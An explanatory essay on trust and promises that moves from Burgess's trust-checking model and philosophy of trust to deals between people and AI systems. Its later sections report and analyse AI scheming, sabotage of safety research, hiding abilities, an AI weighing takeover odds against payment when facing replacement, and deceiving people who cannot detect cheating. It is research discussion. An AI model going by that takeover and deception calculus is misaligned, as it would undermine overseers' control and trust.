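Bergstra and Burgess describe a simpler scheme for a promisee that does not calculate probabilities. The promisee rates the promiser from −2, for strong distrust, to 2, for strong trust. Each kept promise raises the rating by one, up to the maximum of 2, and each broken promise lowers it by one. At 0 the promisee ignores the promiser's promises. A supplier rated 2 therefore loses the client after two broken promises in a row, even if it has kept hundreds. The supplier can then recover only if the client watches its dealings with others or places a small order anyway. Caps on value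 avoid this problem because an agent with a poor rating can still do some work.

### How closely to watch

A client that decides to pay still has to decide how often to check on the work. Burgess treats trust partly as a way of saving this effort. In his account, the client first uses the supplier's past conduct and reputation to decide whether to deal with it at all. If the supplier passes, the client's remaining mistrust determines how often it checks. He writes the rate of checking as

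*v* = √(2(*V*ᵣ − *V*ₛ − risk) / *ρ*)

*V*ₛ is how far the client thinks it can depend on the supplier, and the client compares this with *V*ᵣ, its assessment of its own side of the exchange. "Risk" is the shortfall the client will accept without checking, and *ρ* sets the scale. Suppose *V*ᵣ is 0.9, *V*ₛ is 0.5 and *ρ* is 0.2. A client that accepts no risk checks twice a day, while one that accepts a risk of 0.3 checks once. If *V*ₛ rises to 0.9, the client doesn't need to check.

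Burgess bases the formula on an analogy with energy in physics, so effort increases with the square of the rate of checking. Halving the rate would cut the effort by three quarters. This is doubtful for ordinary inspections, because ten samples usually take about ten times as much effort as one. The broader pattern is more convincing. A client doesn't check suppliers that it avoids or completely trusts, and does most of its checking on those in between, where a sample could change its decision.

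Burgess found some support for this pattern in records of Wikipedia edits. In an NLnet interview, *Mark Burgess* (2024), he says he had expected people to work together because they trusted one another. Instead, editors seemed to come back to a page because they mistrusted what others were doing to it, argued for a while, then got tired and left. *A Quantitative Model Of Trust as a Predictor of Social Group Sizes* (2024) uses data on hundreds of thousands of users to show that a model based on this idea closely predicts how many people take part in each episode. The study treats negative comments and reversed edits as signs of mistrust, although an editor may also reverse a change simply because they disagree about style. Its evidence is about what holds people's attention, so it doesn't show how many checks a client should make.

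Software can check far more often than people can, so the limit is usually the resources that checking uses. Burgess gives the example of a self-driving vehicle that runs on a battery and has to ration its checks more carefully than a program in a data centre. Checks also have to be hard to predict. If a client inspects the first five orders from every supplier and none afterwards, a dishonest supplier can fill those five properly and start cheating on the sixth.

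### Whether trust is more than a probability

Many philosophers would object that the client's estimate measures reliance, not trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* calls accounts like the one used here "risk-assessment views", on which trusting people means relying on them because the risk seems low. Annette Baier objected that people can be betrayed when they trust someone, but only disappointed when they merely rely on something. For example, a person whose alarm clock breaks may be late for work, but the clock has not betrayed them. Baier explained the difference by defining trust as reliance on another person's goodwill.

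According to *Trust, Reliance and the Participant Stance*, Richard Holton holds that trust is reliance from a "participant stance". Roughly, this means treating the other party as somewho can be held responsible and whom it makes sense to resent for a failure. Katherine Hawley instead distinguishes trust from reliance by the other party's commitments. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* illustrates her view with someone who reliably brings too much lunch to work. A colleague might come to depend on the leftovers, but would have no grounds for feeling betrayed if there were none one day, because nobody had committed to sharing them.

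Hawley's account fits promises well because a promise is a commitment. Goodwill seems less essential. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that people often trust strangers without assuming that those strangers bear them goodwill. A client can also consider a supplier's promise binding while believing that the supplier cares only about its next order.

A promiser's motives matter to the estimate when they affect how long it will stay accurate. Suppose two suppliers each have a 0.8 chance of delivering, one because it wants more orders and the other because it takes its promises seriously. If the client announces that this is its last order, the first supplier's probability may fall sharply while the second's stays about the same. A client that recorded only the 0.8 estimate would not expect the drop.

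A client's checks can also affect how likely a promise is to be kept. A person who would have delivered out of goodwill may resent constant inspection, which could make them less likely to deliver. Burgess treats more checking simply as a client's response to doubt.

*Trust, Reliance and the Participant Stance* points out that practical reasons can justify relying on someone but not trusting them. If a sponsor offered the client 20 to place an order, the client would have a better reason to pay but no better reason to believe that the supplier would deliver. The two-number method can handle this difficulty because the money lowers the threshold from 0.4 to 0.2 but doesn't change the estimate. *Towards a Non-Reliance Commitment Account of Trust* (2024) goes further and argues that trust is a belief about what would happen if one relied on the other party, not a form of reliance. The client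 likewise needs to estimate how likely the supplier is to deliver if the client pays, because a supplier may behave differently once it has the money.

People sometimes rely on a promise even when their estimate of its strength is too low to justify it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes parents who lend their teenagers the family car, knowing they may misuse it, in the hope that being trusted will make them more responsible. A client can include a similar benefit in its calculation. If it pays a supplier when its estimate is 0.35, it loses 5 on average, so it would need to expect more than 5 in benefits from better dealings later. It can also include the distress of betrayal. If being cheated would feel as bad as losing another 20, its loss is 60 instead of 40 and its threshold rises to 0.5.

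The estimate does not measure what the supplier owes. A client that pays when the promise strength is 0.45 should not be surprised if nothing arrives on Friday, but the supplier still owes it the data or a refund.

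## Promises between people and AI systems

A supplier that cheats a client usually risks losing something, such as a deposit or future orders. Some researchers worry about an AI so powerful that nobody could take anything from it, and they disagree about whether people could rely on a promise it made while it was still weak. Promises made to AI systems have a similar problem today, because companies control nearly everything their systems see, and a system has no legal remedy if a company breaks its word.

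### Whether a superintelligence would keep an old promise

In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares imagine a young AI that is indifferent to what people want but still weak enough for them to shut down. People could let it grow into a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, if it promised to later spend a significant share of the universe's resources on a future that people would consider wonderful. Yudkowsky and Soares think people should refuse this deal.

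Yudkowsky and Soares argue first that the AI would have no human-style sense of honour. A reputation for keeping promises brings benefits only in the distant future, and natural selection could not easily make people keep only the promises that help their reputation. A general distaste for cheating was easier to evolve, which is why people sometimes keep a promise that no longer benefits them. Developers train AIs by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the numbers in a network to improve its performance. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that this process would produce the same distaste.

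However, language models learn from human writing, so they might pick up a regard for promises by imitation. Yudkowsky and Soares partly concede this, saying that weaker AIs may keep deals, especially if developers have trained them to talk like honourable people and this "mask" still has a lot of control over their actions. But they expect the mask to fail in a superintelligence. They also regard the weak AI and its smarter successor as different persons, and think the first may be unable to bind the second.

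This is a forecast about how an AI's dispositions change as it becomes more capable, and nobody has a superintelligence to test it on. The experiments with current models cannot confirm or refute it either, because many of the models that did not do what they had announced had been told to maximise their own payoffs.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that human honour often fails when one side is much stronger. European powers broke treaties with Native Americans once they could no longer resist, although some Europeans mostly kept their agreements. This history suggests that even an AI with human-style honour might break its promises. It also gives an AI some reason to doubt people, who are currently the stronger party.

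The next step in the argument is that nobody could punish a superintelligence. It would be like a supplier filling its last order, with no future trade to lose. This is hard to dispute if the AI is beyond anyone's reach and does not value keeping its word. If several superintelligences existed, they might refuse to deal with one that broke its promises to them. But Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an AI could keep its word to those able to detect cheating and still deceive people, who can't detect it.

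Finally, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even if the AI could bind itself, people would not know whether it had done so, was lying, or was mistaken about what it would want later. The AI could offer them tools for reading its mind, but they could not tell whether the tools worked. Yudkowsky and Soares compare people to someone buying a used car for $8,000. The car is worth $10,000 if it runs and nothing if it doesn't, so the buyer should be at least 80% sure that it runs. Knowing that 90% of dealers' cars run would not be enough if dealers save the broken ones for buyers who cannot tell the difference.

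Agents that could read each other's minds would not have this problem. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute studied programs that can read each other's source code and play a prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. A program called FairBot cooperates if and only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. The researchers proved that two FairBots always cooperate, even if they are written in different programming languages. People can't use this method with a young AI because they would have to work out what it will decide once it becomes a superintelligence.

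The step about detection seems the strongest of the three, because it applies even to an AI that wants to make an honest deal. But uncertainty alone does not make a deal bad. In another of Yudkowsky and Soares's scenarios, a reckless developer is two months away from building a second AI that would kill everyone and destroy the first AI too. If turning down the first AI's offer meant certain death, people would lose nothing by accepting, so even a 1% chance that it kept its promise would be worth taking.

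Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the superintelligence could look back and conclude that people would have released any AI, whether or not it was going to help them. Being trustworthy would then have contributed nothing to its success. An AI has a practical reason to be trustworthy only if people would have refused to release one that was going to cheat. People that desperate would not have refused, so even 1% may be too optimistic.

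### Deals with AIs that still depend on people

Other researchers accept much of this argument and propose deals only with weaker AIs. In *Making deals with early schemers*, Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris (2025) consider AIs that secretly work against their developers but have at most about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. Such an AI could show its developers how its goals differ from the ones they intended, stop sabotaging safety research, or report security flaws. In return, the developers would donate to a foundation set up to further the AI's interests.

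In this deal, the AI does most of its part first, and the foundation holds most of the money until society is stable and people can investigate what the AI did. In the deal that Yudkowsky and Soares reject, by contrast, people give up their power first and then depend on the AI. Stastny and colleagues argue that delaying most of the payment also gives the AI a stake in people remaining in control. The main problem is then whether the AI can trust people to pay.

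An AI in this position may have no better option. Its developers will probably replace it soon with a more capable model that may not share its goals. Suppose that taking over would be worth 1,000 to the AI, that a failed attempt would be worth nothing, and that people offer it 50 not to try:

| AI's chance of taking over | Average value of trying | Value of the offer if the AI thinks people are 30% likely to pay | Value if it is certain they will pay |
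|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 15 | 50 |
| 3% | 30 | 15 | 50 |
| 10% | 100 | 15 | 50 |

With a 1% chance of a successful takeover, the AI accepts the deal even though it expects people to break their promise. At 3%, it accepts only if it trusts them more, and at 10% it refuses even if it trusts them completely. An AI that could satisfy its goals with modest resources would value a takeover less and might accept at higher odds. The developers have to estimate these odds, and an AI that hides its abilities will look weaker than it is.

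*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* separates what people can check immediately from what they can check only later. If an AI reveals a hidden flaw in a program, its developers can confirm the flaw exists. If it promises not to attempt a takeover, they may not know for years whether it kept its word, so this promise partly shares the weakness of Yudkowsky and Soares's deal. The essay therefore favours deals that both sides can complete soon.

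The same essay questions whether a few researchers or a single company could offer everything an AI might want, since they have no authority to commit the resources of future generations and an AI may realise this. Some deals could also create the behaviour they are meant to expose. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* gives the example of paying an AI $5,000 for each piece of evidence that it has schemed in the past. This could give the AI a reason to scheme and keep the evidence.

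It is also unclear who is bound by such a deal. One copy of a model may agree to something in a conversation that the other copies know nothing about. Stastny and colleagues suggest training the model on documents about the deal, but acknowledge that an AI might still be unconvinced in other situations that it had agreed to anything.

### Why an AI has reason to doubt an offer

Developers test AI systems by putting them in invented situations and watching what they do. A test may give a model a fake chance to steal its own files or report a crime, because waiting for a real one would be dangerous or impractical. A model that receives a generous offer in exchange for a confession may reasonably suspect that the offer is another test.

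An AI model has few ways to check the promises people make to it. A user can falsely claim to speak for the developer, and the developer chooses the model's training data and can alter what it reads. Potham (2026) explains in *Making Credible Deals With AI* that a company could fabricate a foundation's website or a signed contract and show them to the model. No law protects AI systems from fraud.

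Suppose that a genuine offer is worth 50 to an AI, while accepting a false one costs it 10, because its developers learn about its goals and retrain it without paying. The more false offers developers make, the more a genuine one has to pay before the AI will accept:

| Share of such offers that are genuine | AI's average gain from accepting an offer of 50 | Lowest payment worth accepting |
|---|---|---|
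| 50% | 20 | 10 |
| 20% | 2 | 40 |
| 5% | −7 | 190 |
| 1% | −9.4 | 990 |

Developers could respond by raising their offers, but Stastny and colleagues warn that an implausibly high offer may look suspicious. Developers can also make their offers more believable by making fewer false ones.

Ordinary users make false promises too. In 2024, some people found that ChatGPT gave more thorough answers if they promised it $2,000, which they did not intend to pay. Yudkowsky and Soares object to this even though they think ChatGPT is probably not sentient. In their view, people should deal fairly with anything that can make an agreement, and expecting a future AI to break its promises does not entitle people to break theirs first.

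### Rules for being honest with AIs

Lukas Finnveden, an analyst at Redwood Research, proposes three rules in *Being honest with AIs*. Companies could adopt any of them separately, but he would prefer all three.

**No deception about deals.** A company would list the situations in which it might want to negotiate honestly with an AI, such as paying it to reveal its goals or asking whether it consents to its work. The company would not lie in those situations or stage fake versions of them, but could still test models in other invented scenarios. In terms of the table above, this raises the share of genuine offers. Finnveden admits that the boundary is vague. He looked for a more precise rule but found that it would forbid too many harmless experiments, since exchanges that benefit both sides are common in ordinary life.

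He also applies the rule to past research. In one experiment, researchers offered a model a deal for confessing, then did not follow through when it confessed. He thinks researchers should not repeat this. He is more positive about a test by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to Transformer, they let Claude 3 Opus object to tasks it disliked and offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes it chose. Claude accepted more than 75% of the time, and the researchers donated the $4,000. But offering money changed its behaviour no more than offering it the chance to take its objections to Fish, who is responsible for model welfare at Anthropic. The test therefore gives future models an example of a kept promise, but it provides little evidence that payment persuades models. The prompt also contained false statements about how Anthropic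 trains its models. Finnveden suggests that in future tests, researchers promise to honour specific commitments and warn the model that other information may be false.

**An honesty string.** The company would choose a string of characters and never lie to a model when that string is present. It would remove the string from user input so that users could not misuse it. If the company used a cryptographic signature instead, a language model would, as far as Finnveden knows, need outside tools to check it, and the company could tamper with those tools.

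**Compensation.** If an AI was harmed by helping people, the company would try to compensate it, particularly if people had deceived it. The company would store each model and, ideally, its conversations, so that later investigators could work out what it was owed. An AI that believed this promise could cooperate even if it suspected a trick. But the promise means little to an AI that cares only about the next year. Finnveden also acknowledges that no company could match what an AI would gain from a takeover that was likely to succeed.

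All three rules depend on reputation, because nobody could sue a company for lying to its model. Finnveden hopes that companies would be embarrassed to abandon a public commitment. Future models might also learn about the commitment from their training data, and he thinks they may be able to tell years of real public discussion from a forgery.

Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (May 2026) turns these ideas into rules that a company could adopt. A pair of reserved "honesty tags" would mark the start and end of a statement that the company guarantees is not a deliberate lie. Only designated administrators could use the tags, and the company would filter them out of everyone else's messages. It would also train its models to recognise the real tags and reject close imitations.

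The company would log every authorised use of the tags. A compliance officer would review the log each quarter and publish a report on whether the company had followed the rules. The company would also promise not to retaliate against whistleblowers. Where practical, it would include internal records about the policy in its training data, without removing examples of violations, so that a model could learn about the company's failures as well as its successes.

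The honesty rule has two exceptions. Training data may contain the tags next to false statements, because people will discuss the tags online. The company could also test some models with false tagged statements if it could not filter the tags and had trained those models not to trust them. It could still run deceptive experiments outside the tags, but it would not normally make false offers of cooperation to a model it had made ignorant of the policy or confused about it.

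The filter restricts who can use the tags, but the rest of the policy relies on the company's reputation and the conscience of its staff. The compliance officer would make concealment harder, but the draft does not require the officer to be independent of the company. Forethought presents the draft as a rough starting point and leaves open how a company could change the policy and how firmly each part would bind it. The draft states only a broad intention on compensation. A company would need to settle these points before adopting the policy, because an AI that expects payment in ten years has to consider whether the policy will still exist.

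### Promises that other people guarantee

Some of the uncertainty arises because an AI cannot take a company to court. *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (Nardo, 2025) describes a way around this, which came out of a discussion with law professor Gabriel Weil. The company signs separate contracts with several people whom the AI trusts. Each person agrees to recommend publicly that the AI work for the company, and the company agrees to pay that person if the AI behaves safely and usefully and would spend the money acceptably. Each person then promises the AI that they will spend the money as it asks.

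The company's promise to each person is an ordinary contract, which includes the recommendation so that both sides have an obligation, as contract law requires. The person's promise to the AI has no legal force and depends on the person's character and reputation. Nardo lists people an AI might choose, including the philosopher Toby Ord and Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, and suggests choosing people in several countries in case one legal system fails.

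The AI still has to believe that the contracts exist. Suppose it thinks there is a 0.5 probability that they do, a 0.9 probability that a court would make the company pay, and a 0.8 probability that each person would pass on the money. On average, it would then expect 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 36% of the payment. Dividing the money among five people does not change this average, but it makes the AI much less likely to lose everything to dishonest guarantors. Dividing the money does not protect the AI if the company has invented all five contracts.

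Mikhail Samin raised this problem in a comment on the proposal, and Nardo replied that he had no clever solution. An AI that can browse the internet freely and hold video calls is harder to fool than one that sees only filtered text. David Manheim pointed out that such an AI is also harder to supervise, so a company might have to give up some safety to make its promises believable.

Another commenter suggested giving the money to an escrow agent, so that the guarantors could decide whether the AI had earned it without being tempted to keep it. Katalina Hernandez, a lawyer, asked what would stop the company from bankrupting a guarantor or settling quietly. Stephen Fowler objected to the whole idea, arguing that prominent researchers should not feel obligated to a non-human entity that might manipulate them. This objection is serious if guarantors can influence how the company treats the AI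 now, but weaker if they only decide how to spend a limited sum after the danger has passed.

Stastny and colleagues would similarly use the law to bind their foundation's trustees to the AI's interests as far as possible, but they expect this to be difficult and would also choose trustees who care about the task. Nardo has come to think that most of the credibility in such schemes comes from particular people who tend to keep their promises, rather than from the legal arrangements.

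### Developers' records on their own commitments

No developer appears to have adopted an honesty policy of this kind. In the constitution that describes the values it wants Claude to have, Anthropic writes that it cares about being honest with Claude but is still weighing this against the need to test Claude in artificial scenarios. Anthropic also hopes to find ways to help Claude trust it "when it counts". These are statements of intention, which Anthropic can revise without breaking a promise.

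The constitution also contains some firmer commitments. Anthropic commits to keeping the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of every model it has released or used significantly inside the company, for as long as the company exists, except in extreme cases such as a legal order to delete them. It also commits to interviewing models before retiring them and recording any preferences they have about future models. Storing the weights would make later compensation possible, but does not commit Anthropic to paying any. Anthropic explicitly does not promise Claude a future in which people treat AI systems with appropriate care, and says only that it will try to do its part. Its willingness to say what it can't promise makes its firmer commitments somewhat more believable.

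An AI or a member of the public can also look at how developers have treated their other voluntary commitments. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a framework for testing powerful models and holding back those that are too dangerous. *AI Safety Frameworks* (2026), from the website The AI Downside, points out that each company sets its own thresholds, judges its own compliance and can rewrite the rules. OpenAI's framework lets it relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model first.

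In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the commitments that had required it to pause even if its competitors did not. The usual argument for such a change is that a company that stops alone may let less careful developers take the lead. This argument fits the strategy Anthropic had described in its constitution a month earlier, where it called its work a bet that taking part in AI development is better than abstaining. Anthropic also acknowledged there that competition and commercial pressure shape what it does, and that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably proceed more cautiously.

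Even so, observers can reasonably lower their trust in Anthropic's other commitments that are hard to keep. Competition was a foreseeable reason to abandon a unilateral pause, and a promise to stop is most valuable when stopping is hard. Someone who relied on the promise, such as an employee who joined because of it, has lost something even though Anthropic announced the change openly. But the decision is weaker evidence about commitments that are easier to keep, such as storing old models. It also differs from secretly continuing while claiming to have paused, because outsiders learned they could no longer rely on the promise.

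Internal reporting channels can expose a company that breaks its current rules, but they cannot prevent it from changing those rules. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments*, for example, describes an anonymous channel through which staff can report possible violations of the company's safety commitments. An AI that expects payment many years from now faces the same risk of a rule change, because the company could revise its compensation policy before then. A contract like the ones Nardo describes would offer more protection, since the company could not normally cancel it without the other party's consent.
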